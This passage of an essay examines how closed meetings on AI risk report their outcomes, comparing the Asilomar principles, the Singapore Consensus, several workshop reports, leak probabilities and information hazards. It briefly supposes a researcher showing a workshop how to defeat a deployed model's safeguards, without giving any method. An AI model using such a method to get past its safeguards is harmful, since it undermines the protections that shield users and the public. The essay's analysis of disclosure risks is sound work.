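Some fields may be too divided for the method to work. Blue and Hogan recount that many organisers of the original recombinant DNA conference attended a follow-up 25 years later, where participants concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had become so polarised that consensus was difficult or impossible, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves.

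### Two later procedures

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities from a conference on 26 April 2025, which more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. According to the paper, an eight-member planning committee based a draft on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 33 governments backed, and about a dozen other research agendas, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The committee sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments.

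The document sorts research into three areas. Assessment covers ways of measuring what a system can do and what harm it might cause. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening if something goes wrong. Song and colleagues also point out work that rivals might share out of self-interest, such as methods for setting risk thresholds, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information.

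They describe no vote. The committee avoided much of the likely disagreement by limiting the document to technical research and excluding AI policy. It also tried to include the topics and terms that participants suggested. This makes consensus easier to reach than requiring a threshold of support for each topic, because one researcher's topic can be added without removing another's. But a list that grows to satisfy everyone is less helpful to a funder who has to choose among topics. And since the committee decided which comments to accept, a participant could be listed as a contributor despite having objected to a passage.

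For the 2026 principles on AI in nuclear and biological security, the meeting came first and the text afterwards. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar on 8 and 9 April. The centre's agenda, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), set aside little time for the principles. Small groups were to discuss them on the first afternoon "if time permits", and they were listed again as the last item of the closing session. The agenda included no vote. Five days after the meeting, the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) announced that the secretariat would soon produce a statement.

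The seven principles appeared on 18 June, ten weeks after the conference. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) opens "We, the Secretariat, adopt" and lists five names. The five write that they acted "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts, but they do not claim that the experts agreed. They were less precise in an article published the same day, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), where they write that the principles "arose from" the conference. A hurried reader could take this to mean that the conference had approved them.

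| | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Singapore Consensus (2025) | Nuclear and biological principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted | The organisers, then small groups of guests | A planning committee of eight, with help from writing coordinators | A secretariat of five |
| Who could object | All guests, in two surveys and in small groups | All participants, through comments on the draft | Participants in the discussions; it is unclear whether they saw the final wording |
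| Who endorsed | At least 90% of participants for each principle; later, anyone who signed | Nobody by vote; contributors appear by name in a personal capacity | The secretariat |
| Record of dissent | No votes or failed items; some signatories gave reservations in interviews | No minority opinion in the account of the process | No votes or minority opinion |

The secretariat had only five people to satisfy, so it could be more demanding. Its second principle requires any AI system that supports decisions about nuclear weapons to be open to audit by civilian and military authorities, in peacetime and in a crisis. Militaries should deploy new systems for surveillance and nuclear command only when these are "shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". The nearest equivalent in the 2017 list is principle 18, that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. The comparison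 is not entirely fair, because the secretariat consisted of specialists writing about a narrower subject. But the rule on surveillance systems probably would not have passed a 90% vote in a group that included officials and staff of US weapons laboratories.

### What a signature proves

A person who signs a list of principles accepts it as a whole, at least enough to be publicly associated with it, but may still object to parts of it. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended in 2017, said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he signed because the principles consolidated earlier lists and seemed to be heading in the right direction, but he criticised several of them. He found "beneficial" undefined, and he worried that "commensurate" in principle 21 might let a huge but extremely unlikely disaster dominate the calculation. He also thought the principle of shared benefit assumed a theory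 of ethics that can justify harming a few people for the good of many.

These are serious reservations, and nobody could have guessed them from his signature. They do not make the signature insincere. People often sign a text because they prefer it to no text at all. A reader who wants to know what signatories think of a particular sentence has to ask them.

The number of signatures is even less informative about the meeting. The 2017 principles have 5,720, but the Future of Life Institute lets anyone sign through its website. Conn lists fewer than 160 people at the conference, so even if all of them signed, they would make up less than 3% of the total. The other signatories took no part in the discussions and could not change the wording. Signatories are easy to mistake for guests, which may be why Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000.

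Signatories also tend to be described more impressively when other people cite them. An earlier count on the Future of Life Institute's page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 "others". AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the text of a resolution introduced in California in 2023, gives updated figures of 1,797 and 3,923, which add up to the current total. But it describes the second group as "leaders in government, industry, and academia".

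### Use by governments and companies

California provides the clearest evidence that a government used any of these texts. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and shows that the Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate in August. The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

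The principles reached a legislature, in a resolution whose title named where they came from. But a resolution of this kind only expresses a legislature's opinion and does not oblige a company or an official to do anything, which may be why it was so easy to support.

Five years later the California State Assembly took up another resolution, ACR 96, which an Assembly committee analysis calls "virtually identical" to the first. The analysis describes the principles as meant to put people's wellbeing above corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits. The Assembly passed the resolution by 74 votes to 0. The last step in the history given by CalMatters (2023) is its referral to a Senate committee that August. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but this is probably a mistake, since that was the last day of the legislative session.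 The first resolution may have led to little, since its supporters proposed nothing more concrete the second time.

The Future of Life Institute also cited its own principles in its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter quotes principle 20 and describes the list as "widely-endorsed", as Blue and Hogan note. The consensus statement was useful here because the Institute could hold signatories to a sentence they had already accepted, but the citation does not show that the principles had persuaded anyone outside the Institute's circle.

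Evidence that companies used the principles is weaker. The Future of Life Institute advertises endorsements from research leaders at Google DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, but these people signed as individuals, which does not commit their companies. Showing influence would require a company policy that cites the principles or a decision that managers would have made differently without them, and the endorsements are not evidence of either.

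Lin told Gizmodo that norms can work without legal force. His example was the United States, which had not joined the treaty against anti-personnel landmines but, he said, obeyed it anyway for fear of condemnation. The argument has some merit, but it depends on other people being able to recognise a violation. It is much harder to tell whether a laboratory has pursued "undirected intelligence" than whether an army has laid a mine.

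It is too early to judge the newer texts by this standard. Singapore's government was involved in the Singapore Consensus from the start, since two of the five writing coordinators worked for its Infocomm Media Development Authority, but it is unclear whether any funder has changed its spending because of it. Shaw and colleagues write of the 2026 principles that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they do not name, have endorsed "the need for an ongoing Asilomar process". But a company can want the meetings to continue without accepting any of the seven principles. The James Martin Center plans a second conference for April 2027, where it could hold an anonymous vote on the principles and publish the result for each one, including any that fail.

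## Workshop reports, personal accounts and leaks

Many closed meetings end without a vote or a list of signatures, and someone later turns their notes into a paper. A workshop report is easier to produce than a consensus statement because only its authors have to agree on it, and it can be longer and more specific. It is also harder to interpret, because the reader has to work out which sentences reflect the meeting and which reflect the authors' own views.

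### From a workshop in Oxford to a published report

The February 2017 workshop in Oxford had the title "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. They and their co-authors set out in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* how the discussion became a report:

1. The first day, 19 February, began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, which concentrated on risks that few people had explored.
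2. In the afternoon the participants split into groups twice, first to discuss areas of security and possible attacks, then to discuss defences.
3. On 20 February a smaller group met. It agreed that somebody should produce a research agenda, and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable, so that the report would have a focus.
4. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors wrote a draft, using notes from the workshop and their own research from before and after it.
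5. They sent the draft to everyone who had attended and to some further experts.
6. They published the report in February 2018, a year after the workshop.

The vote on the second day presumably had a strong influence on the report, but the appendix gives neither the number of voters nor the result. Anyone who attended only the first day could comment on the draft later but could not vote.

The appendix names 36 participants, 16 of whom are among the report's 26 authors. The other 10 authors do not appear to have been in Oxford. The report also cites work published after the workshop, such as an October 2017 paper on a program that taught itself to play Go.

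The participants' views therefore appear only occasionally. For example, the authors mention "substantial skepticism" at the workshop about formal verification of AI systems, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended. The sceptics thought modern systems were too complex for this, but the authors do not say how many sceptics there were.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly makes claims in its authors' own names and supports them with references. It argues, for example, that attackers have had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one, and that AI will let them do both. Twenty-six named people have taken responsibility for this argument, and readers can examine it and look up the sources without knowing who first made it in Oxford, or whether anyone did.

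The drawback is that readers can't tell what the workshop itself contributed. The 36 participants may have improved the report a great deal, or Brundage and Avin might have written much the same thing without them. The report thanks the participants for "invaluable contributions", but such thanks are customary and so are weak evidence of the workshop's influence.

The report also warns that not all participants necessarily endorse all its findings. This is fair, but the list of participants includes some well-known people, and a hurried reader may take their names as a sign of approval. A participant who disliked the report could not correct this impression without publicly criticising her hosts.

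### Quotations from the GPT-3 workshop

Brundage also helped to write up a workshop on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, held under the Chatham House Rule on 14 October 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) describes the discussion between researchers from OpenAI, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities. It came out in February 2021.

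Its four authors call it a summary of discussions "rather than a research paper", so they leave out a reference list. It is a much better record of a conversation than the Oxford report. One participant said that the steady growth of abilities with model size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Another called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system for which it was "not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence.

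These quotations comply with the Rule, and their original wording is more useful than a paraphrase to a historian who wants to know how GPT-3 struck people in 2020. A paraphrase such as "A participant thought GPT-3 raised questions about general intelligence" would be accurate but dull and easy to forget.

According to the report, participants also suggested that the developers of a model like GPT-3 might have a lead of only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. They widely agreed that leading developers should use their position to set responsible norms for the field, and the authors treat the short lead as a reason for urgency.

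The paper does not say what kind of participant gave the estimate, or how many people agreed with it. A researcher at OpenAI might have based it on what the company knew about its competitors, whereas a philosopher or a linguist would probably have been guessing.

The forecast is also hard to check in hindsight, because its terms are vague and the speaker can't be identified and asked to clarify them. If the months ran from the publication of GPT-3 in May 2020, the lead was due to end between November 2020 and February 2021, by which time the report had only just appeared. If they ran from the workshop, it was due to end between April and July 2021. "Reproduce" could also mean building a model of the same size or one that works equally well.

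### Other ways to write up a meeting

Friedl and Nicholas (2024) interpreted the same Rule more strictly in *Regulating Large Language Models*, their report on a roundtable held on 20 July 2023. At the event, hosted by New York University's Information Law Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, 27 scholars and digital-rights advocates discussed how the law should deal with language models. They explain that, because of the Rule, their report contains no participants' names and no "direct quotes or attributions".

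Leaving out quotations goes further than the Rule requires, but it is a sensible precaution because wording can be a clue to the speaker. However, Friedl and Nicholas's report calls the two experts who introduced each topic the "technical" and the "legal" discussion leader, which links several remarks to one person. The technical leader on market concentration, for example, divided the supply chain for language models into five layers, then warned of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same underlying model and so reject the same people. A specialist who knows who works on both subjects might be able to guess the name even without quotations.

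Other authors name the participants and conceal only who said what. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) thanks 32 people by name, "and others", for taking part in a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024 or a virtual workshop on 16 December. It adds that participants do not necessarily endorse the recommendations.

They also published a first draft in November, after the roundtable, and a revised version in February, after the workshop. The draft dealt with risks from the malicious use of a model's capabilities. The revised version also covers harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination by automated systems, and includes case studies. A reader can learn more about the workshop's influence by comparing the two versions than from an author's assurance that the discussion was valuable. The comparison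 does not isolate that influence, because the authors also received comments by email and followed new European drafts on regulation.

A workshop report can also list participants as authors. OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures, which are steps such as crisis hotlines that reduce mistrust between states. The resulting paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), lists 23 names on its title page and mentions that some participants chose to remain anonymous. The 23 contributed as participants, writers or editors, so it is unclear which of them attended, but the title page gives their employers. Ten worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or the AI company Hugging Face, which is relevant because one of the proposals is that developers should share safety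 data with each other.

Workshop reports do not always list every participant as an author. More than 45 people attended a meeting on AI openness and safety that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as co-authors, but its title page has only 20 names. The planners of the Singapore conference on research priorities sent drafts of the update to their consensus document to all participants, and the update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), opens with the full list of contributors.

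The table compares six of these meetings with a workshop on AI security whose report came out in 2026.

| Meeting | Date | People | Delay before publication | Names in the report | How the report gives remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses of AI, Oxford | 19–20 February 2017 | 36 | 12 months | Participants | Mostly in the authors' own words, as their own claims |
| GPT-3 | 14 October 2020 | Not stated | 4 months | Authors only | Unattributed quotations and paraphrase |
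| Confidence-building measures | Not stated (report: August 2023) | Not stated | Not stated | 23 authors, many of them participants | Paraphrase |
| Regulating language models, New York University | 20 July 2023 | 27 | 5 to 17 months | Authors and contributors only | Paraphrase; no quotations |
| Intolerable risks, Berkeley and online | 12 November and 16 December 2024 | At least 32 | 2 months after the second meeting | 32 participants | Mostly in the authors' own words, as their own claims |
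| AI openness and safety, San Francisco | 19 November 2024 | More than 45 | 7 months | 20 authors | Mostly in the authors' own words, as their own claims |
| AI security priorities | Unclear (report: July 2026) | 14 | Unclear | Authors and some people they thank | Rankings from average scores |

The delays are long for a field that moves as fast as AI. The Oxford report looked five years ahead, so it was still useful after a year's delay, and its authors used the time to add newer research. A forecast that a lead would last six to nine months would have been out of date by then.

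### What "one participant said" is worth

Suppose a workshop report contains the sentence "One participant said that frontier developers cannot protect their models from theft." Strictly, this means that at least one person said something the authors understood this way. The speaker may have believed it or been testing an argument, and everyone else may have agreed or thought it absurd and moved on.

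An opinion's appearance in a workshop report is not strong evidence that it has much support. If 5% of experts hold a view, and 27 experts chosen at random attend a meeting, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them holds it. A report on a meeting the size of the New York roundtable could therefore include many opinions that hardly anyone shares. The report's writers choose which opinions to print, and are more likely to pick a striking remark than a sensible but familiar one.

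Readers also can't tell how many people spoke. Tamkin and colleagues attribute about 20 remarks to unnamed individuals, using labels such as "one participant", "one discussant" and "someone". These could be 20 different people or only a few.

Words like "several" and "many" help a little, but authors rarely define them. Shoker and colleagues give more detail, reporting that two small groups independently compared a possible international body for AI with the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the groups did not confer, one persuasive guest cannot have been responsible for both comparisons. The comparison was already common in 2023, though, so the groups' agreement shows that the idea was popular but not that it was good.

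The larger difficulty is that outsiders cannot take account of who was speaking. The GPT-3 report includes a remark that OpenAI can control the use of its model more easily by offering it through an interface than by releasing it for anyone to download. An independent critic of OpenAI who said this would be conceding a point, while an OpenAI employee would be defending the company's business model, though the employee might still be right.

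Knowing who made a remark could also reasonably lead readers to give it more weight. Some participants suggested that companies like OpenAI do not have the standing to decide on society's behalf which biases a model should avoid. Outside critics often say this, but an employee of such a company who said it would have been arguing against her employer's interest. Tamkin and colleagues presumably know whether the speakers were employees or outsiders, and two of the four worked for OpenAI at the time of the workshop.

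A rough calculation shows how much omitting a speaker's name can matter. Suppose someone at a workshop says that a safeguard works, and a reader had previously put the chance of that at 50%. An independent expert would say so 80% of the time if the safeguard works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. An employee of the company that built it would say so 90% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it doesn't.

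| What the reader knows about the speaker | Probability that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| She is the independent expert | 89% |
| She is the employee | 60% |
| She is equally likely to be either | 71% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Leaving out the name makes readers trust the independent expert too little and the employee too much.

Errors are also hard to correct. A speaker who thinks a report has misquoted her can't say so publicly without revealing that the remark was hers. She can complain privately to the authors, and circulating a draft, as the Oxford authors did, lets her do so before publication. This protects participants from careless authors and gives outsiders some indirect reassurance, but outsiders still can't check the report themselves.

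Non-attribution is a problem when the reader has to rely on the speaker's knowledge or honesty, as with forecasts, claims about what happens inside a company, and judgements of what is important. It doesn't matter when an unnamed participant points out a flaw in an argument or suggests an experiment, because the reader can check the argument and anybody can run the experiment.

### Conflicts of interest among unnamed experts

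In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report expert ratings of the importance of projects to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. They worked mainly at RAND, an American research institute, and at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They began with five interviews and used them to list 60 possible projects. Then 14 experts met under the Chatham House Rule, proposed additions, and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

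The authors disclose that three of them work for Irregular, and that two of these three founded the company and own shares in it. The authors acknowledge that several recommendations, including standards for testing and auditing AI companies, could expand the market for what Irregular sells. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and they acknowledge that the recommendations could expand its market too. RAND gave this disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for signs that the method or the recommendations favoured the authors.

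But the authors also say that expert input determined the priorities and their order. The report describes the 14 workshop experts only by sector and field, with seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Some of the seven may work for firms that sell security audits, or for developers who would have to pay for them. Readers cannot find out, because the disclosure covers only the report's authors and not the experts who did the ranking.

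The scoring method makes this more serious than it sounds. To estimate cost-effectiveness, the authors converted the five possible ratings into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If all 14 experts rate a project 4, its average importance is 10. If one unnamed expert changes his rating to 5, the average rises to (13 × 10 + 100) / 14, or about 16.4, which raises the project's cost-effectiveness by 64%. On the original scale, the same change would raise the average by less than 2%.

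There is no evidence that any expert voted for their own business. Standards for testing AI security ranked second for cost-effectiveness and auditing methods ranked seventh for importance, and both may well deserve their places. There is also a reason for the conversion, since one vital project may be worth many useful ones. But because the method gives so much influence to one enthusiastic rating, it needs some check on why experts are enthusiastic.

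Publishing interests in aggregate would be a modest improvement. Gekker and colleagues could have stated, for example, how many of the 14 worked for companies that sell security services. This would rarely identify anyone if the number was larger than one. They already report disagreement in aggregate, using a shade of pink to show how far the experts' ratings of each project differed, so readers can see where opinion was divided without learning who took which side.

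The Oxford and RAND reports show how hard it is to tell whether expert opinion has changed when participants are hard to trace. In 2017 there was substantial scepticism about formal verification. In the 2026 report, the experts ranked the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. They may have changed their minds, and the report gives a good reason for doing so: AI systems can now write much of the code that made verification extremely laborious. The report is also mainly concerned with verifying the computers and networks around an AI model, which is easier than verifying the model itself. But the sceptics may also not have been invited. Readers cannot check, because the earlier report names participants without counting the sceptics, and the later one gives scores without names.

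### Accounts the convenor does not control

Participants also write about meetings on their own initiative. A convenor can ask them to be discreet but cannot edit what they publish. Scott Alexander, for example, wrote a post on Slate Star Codex about the 2017 Asilomar conference. He mostly followed the conference's policy against reporting who said what, and did not name speakers when he described the sessions.

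Alexander was more relaxed about conversations outside the sessions. He recalls sharing a car from the airport with the inventor of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, and a United Nations weapons inspector. Another passenger jokingly asked the inspector whether he had ever argued with Saddam Hussein, and he said that he had. Alexander also names the philosopher David Chalmers and quotes his greeting. Naming Chalmers would have breached the Chatham House Rule, but Alexander does not seem to have broken the Future of Life Institute's terms, which were different, and the institute itself published the guests' names. One reader found it mysterious that Alexander had withheld the name of the moderator at his table, since most people at the conference would know who it was.

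Personal accounts have some advantages over workshop reports. Each has a single named author, whose tastes readers can learn to discount and who doesn't have to be polite about the programme. The author may also mention things the organisers would have left out. Alexander writes that the participants, mostly American and European, realised they lacked contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. He asked any such researchers reading his account to get in touch.

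He also shows how to check an unattributed impression. He had the impression that most of the economists at Asilomar were convinced technology was already causing unemployment. A friend warned him that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, so he looked up a survey of leading economists. Those economists were uncertain but leaned the same way. This check worked because the claim was about a whole profession, which somebody had surveyed, and it would not work for a claim about what happens inside one company.

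Books reach more readers, and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) tells the story of the Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark helped organise the conference, so he was well placed to ask people for permission. The book's best-known exchange comes from a private party, where Larry Page of Google accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring human beings over digital minds. Parties have no convenor or agreed terms, so Tegmark broke none, although guests may not expect to appear in a book.

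Many leaks to the press are not breaches. Under the Chatham House Rule, a participant may tell a journalist what was said without naming anyone, though an off-the-record meeting does not allow this. The journalist has not agreed to the rule and may print whatever she can find out. In January 2024 the press revealed that American AI companies had been holding unpublicised talks with Chinese experts in Geneva. It was not obvious that anyone had broken a promise, since that would depend on the terms of the talks and on who spoke to the reporters.

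A court can override a promise of confidentiality. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public many emails that the company's founders wrote from 2015 onwards. Those emails were between business partners and not covered by any meeting's terms, and there seems to be no well-known case of a court exposing the discussions at a workshop on AI risk. But a judge can order a convenor to hand over notes, just as a judge can order a company to hand over emails, and the Chatham House Rule would give the convenor no legal grounds to refuse. The only dependable protection is to have nothing to hand over. Gekker and colleagues worked from notes in their first five interviews and made no recordings or transcripts.

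## Information too dangerous to publish

A leak from a closed meeting usually puts the speaker most at risk, but some remarks could hurt people who weren't there. For example, a security researcher might explain to a workshop how to get past the safeguards of a widely used AI model. The Chatham House Rule would stop other guests from identifying her, but they could still publish her method, and an attacker could then use it.

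The Chatham House Rule protects speakers' identities but lets participants repeat what was said, so it doesn't keep dangerous information secret. It may even make disclosure more likely, because a speaker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to hesitate before showing off a dangerous discovery.

### Dangerous, valuable or embarrassing

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition is very broad, and his examples range from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to the result of a match his father was hoping to watch later. He does not try to weigh the harms against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to keep it secret.

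Three of his categories cover most of the dangerous content that could come up at a meeting:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person can work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible may be enough to set others to work on it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which known facts are most useful for doing harm, which saves an attacker a long search.

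Attention hazards are awkward for AI risk workshops because many of these workshops exist to rank threats. Bostrom observes that the better a group focuses on its own side's greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful its conclusions are to an enemy.

His catalogue also includes milder harms. A competitor may gain from a firm's secrets, and a person may suffer when an embarrassing fact comes out. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of being taken for cranks. This last hazard fits the early history of AI risk well, and non-attribution is a sensible remedy for it. The table applies his categories to remarks a guest might make at a meeting.

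| Remark | Hazard | What causes the harm | Does the Rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working method for defeating a model's safeguards | Data | The content | No |
| A new kind of attack, described in outline | Idea | The content | No |
| A ranking of known weaknesses by the damage they would allow | Attention | The content | No |
| A developer's unpublished training technique | Competitiveness | The content, but mainly to the developer | No |
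| An employee's doubts about her company's safety tests | Embarrassment | Mainly the link to her name | Yes, unless people guess who she is |
| A forecast that sounds eccentric | Signalling | The link to the speaker's name | Yes |

A convenor can sort most remarks by imagining a stranger reading them without the speaker's name. If the stranger could use a remark to hurt the public, it is dangerous. If the stranger could use it only to compete with a company, it is commercially sensitive. If it is harmless without the name, the Chatham House Rule is enough protection.

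Some remarks belong in several rows. News that a developer guards its models badly is embarrassing to the developer, welcome to its rivals and useful to thieves. A company can therefore present an embarrassment as a danger. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warns against using fears of misuse as a pretext for secrecy that protects a company's competitive position, and asks people who withhold research to give their reasons publicly.

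Little of what people discuss at general meetings on AI risk seems dangerous to publish. The programme in Puerto Rico covered jobs, forecasts, law and the long-term future, and none of it seems likely to have helped an attacker. Dangerous information is therefore a weak reason to close a whole conference, though it may be a good reason to close a session on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How the risk grows with the room

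An off-the-record promise covers content, but every guest has to keep it. Let q be the probability that a given guest passes something on, and n the number of guests. If the guests act independently and are all equally likely to talk, the chance that the information gets out is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each guest independently has a 2% chance of leaking the information, the chance that at least one leaks it is 18% with 10 guests and 64% with 50. It passes 50% with the 35th guest. To keep it below 5%, a convenor could tell at most two people.

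The 2% is an invented figure for guests who have promised to say nothing. Under the Chatham House Rule, q could easily be 20%, and the chance of a leak with 10 guests would then be 89%. The chance also grows over time. If each guest has a 2% chance of talking every year, the chance of a leak from a group of 10 within a decade is 87%.

Some guests are more discreet than others. If nine of the ten each have a 0.5% chance of talking and the tenth has a 15.5% chance, the average is still 2%, and the chance of a leak is 19%, compared with 18% when all ten are equally discreet. But if the convenor leaves out the tenth guest, the chance of a leak falls from 19% to 4%. Leaving out one of ten equally discreet guests would only reduce it from 18% to 17%.

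The assumption that guests act independently is even less realistic, because they often talk for the same reason. Suppose the convenor forgets to explain the terms at one meeting in ten, and each guest then has a 20% chance of talking. At the other meetings, nobody talks. The average guest again has a 2% chance of talking, but the information gets out 9% of the time with 10 guests and 10% of the time with 50. Inviting fewer people therefore hardly helps, while explaining the terms clearly at the start of every meeting would solve the problem.

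Other kinds of dependence make large meetings worse than the formula suggests. Guests may feel less need to protect a secret that 50 people know, and a guest who talks is harder to identify among 50 suspects than among 10. If these effects doubled q to 4%, the chance of a leak with 50 guests would rise from 64% to 87%. A guest may also talk because he has heard that someone else already has. That does not affect the chance of a first leak, but it makes the information spread faster afterwards.

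Guests can leak information in good faith. Each guest has to judge whether a piece of information is really dangerous, and the guest who worries least will be the first to repeat it. The formula also counts every leak equally, even though a guest who breaks her promise by telling her husband has probably not helped a terrorist.

### Precautions and their limits

As a precaution, the convenor can move dangerous material into a smaller session for the people who need to hear it, and can forbid notes and recordings. Such a ban protects data better than ideas, since few people can remember a twenty-step procedure after hearing it once, whereas an idea may fit into a sentence. It also makes an accurate workshop report much harder to write.

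Another option is to have someone check each talk in advance and remove details that the audience doesn't need. The checker must know enough to recognise a hazard, and cannot check the questions after the talk, when an expert in the audience may supply the missing step.

The written report can also omit details. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that openness ranges from a vague description of an achievement to source code with a trained model and instructions. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power other people need to repeat the work. In computer security, people often publish a demonstration that an attack is possible without releasing the fully working version. The paper admits that withholding details also slows legitimate research.

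A case from chemistry shows the limits of this approach. A Swiss government laboratory invited a small drug-discovery company to speak at a 2021 security conference about how people might misuse its AI software. The company's scientists had never considered the question. To prepare the talk, they set a program that normally avoids toxic molecules to look for them, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000, including a known nerve agent. They made none of the molecules, and when they published an account, they left out details of the method, which only the journal's reviewers could see. That reduced the data hazard, but the account still gives its readers the idea, which the scientists might never have had without the invitation.

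Heavy-handed secrecy can also backfire, because an enemy who notices it may conclude that the information is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, if a convenor's programme lists a "secret session" on a particular weakness, readers learn where to look.

### The scenarios in the Oxford report

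Writing up the 2017 Oxford workshop meant deciding how much to publish about attacks. The report contains several short stories. In one, an attacker hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, which mixes with a ministry's own robots and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. In another, criminals learn from a woman's online profile that she likes model trains, and use a model train advertisement to infect her computer and steal the password to a security robot.

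*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* presents its attack scenarios as illustrations of what is plausible and warns that they are not "definitive forecasts". Some of the attacks were already happening on a small scale, and others might never become possible. The paper does not appear to discuss whether publishing the scenarios could help an attacker, although it suggests that researchers in especially sensitive areas might assess this risk before publishing their own results.

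The omission is probably harmless. The stories contain no working instructions, so they are mainly an attention hazard, and a mild one because a terrorist could think of putting a bomb in a machine without reading a research report. The authors also wanted policymakers and companies to prepare defences, which would have been difficult without describing the attacks. Participants could have objected to the draft, but readers can't tell whether any did, or whether the authors left out something worse. It would have been reassuring to read that the authors had considered the risks of publishing, but mentioning any removed scenarios might have led people to try to guess what they were.

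The report suggests that research too risky to publish in full be shared only with organisations that meet agreed conditions, such as having good security routines or accepting random inspections. It does not say who would choose them.

### The GPT-2 dinner

OpenAI put some of these suggestions into practice in early 2019. It published a paper on GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly human-like text, without releasing the trained weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many researchers saw this as a bid for publicity and complained that it made OpenAI's work harder to verify. People in AI policy mostly approved, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky.

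In early March the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and research groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss whether researchers should submit risky work for review before publishing it. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes an exercise in which groups of guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. Each panel discussed whether to publish an invented advance, including its paper, code, training data and trained model. The advances included software that generates video and software that finds security flaws in other programs.

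Because the breakthroughs were imaginary, the guests could argue about dangerous research without revealing any. The weakness of this approach is that the guests had nothing to lose. A researcher may vote to withhold an imaginary breakthrough but feel differently about withholding two years of her own work.

According to Leibowicz and colleagues, the guests doubted that one organisation could keep a result from the world for long, since other laboratories would probably reach it within months or years. They thought it more realistic to ask how long to delay publication and what defences people could build in the meantime. Several said that the threat of a press leak sometimes pushes an organisation to publish before it is ready. Many thought it easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after finishing it.

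In a short survey afterwards, 20 researchers disagreed about what to do. Some thought openness was almost always best, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred to share results within trusted groups. The post does not include the number who held each view. The respondents did agree that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

Lawfare reports that in May OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 and announced that it would share two still larger ones with a limited number of partners working on countermeasures. Solaiman et al. (2019) explain in *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* that this "staged release" gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits before each new step. It is unclear whether the dinner influenced the plan. The guests had judged imaginary systems, and the post about the evening doesn't mention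 staged release or any confidentiality terms.

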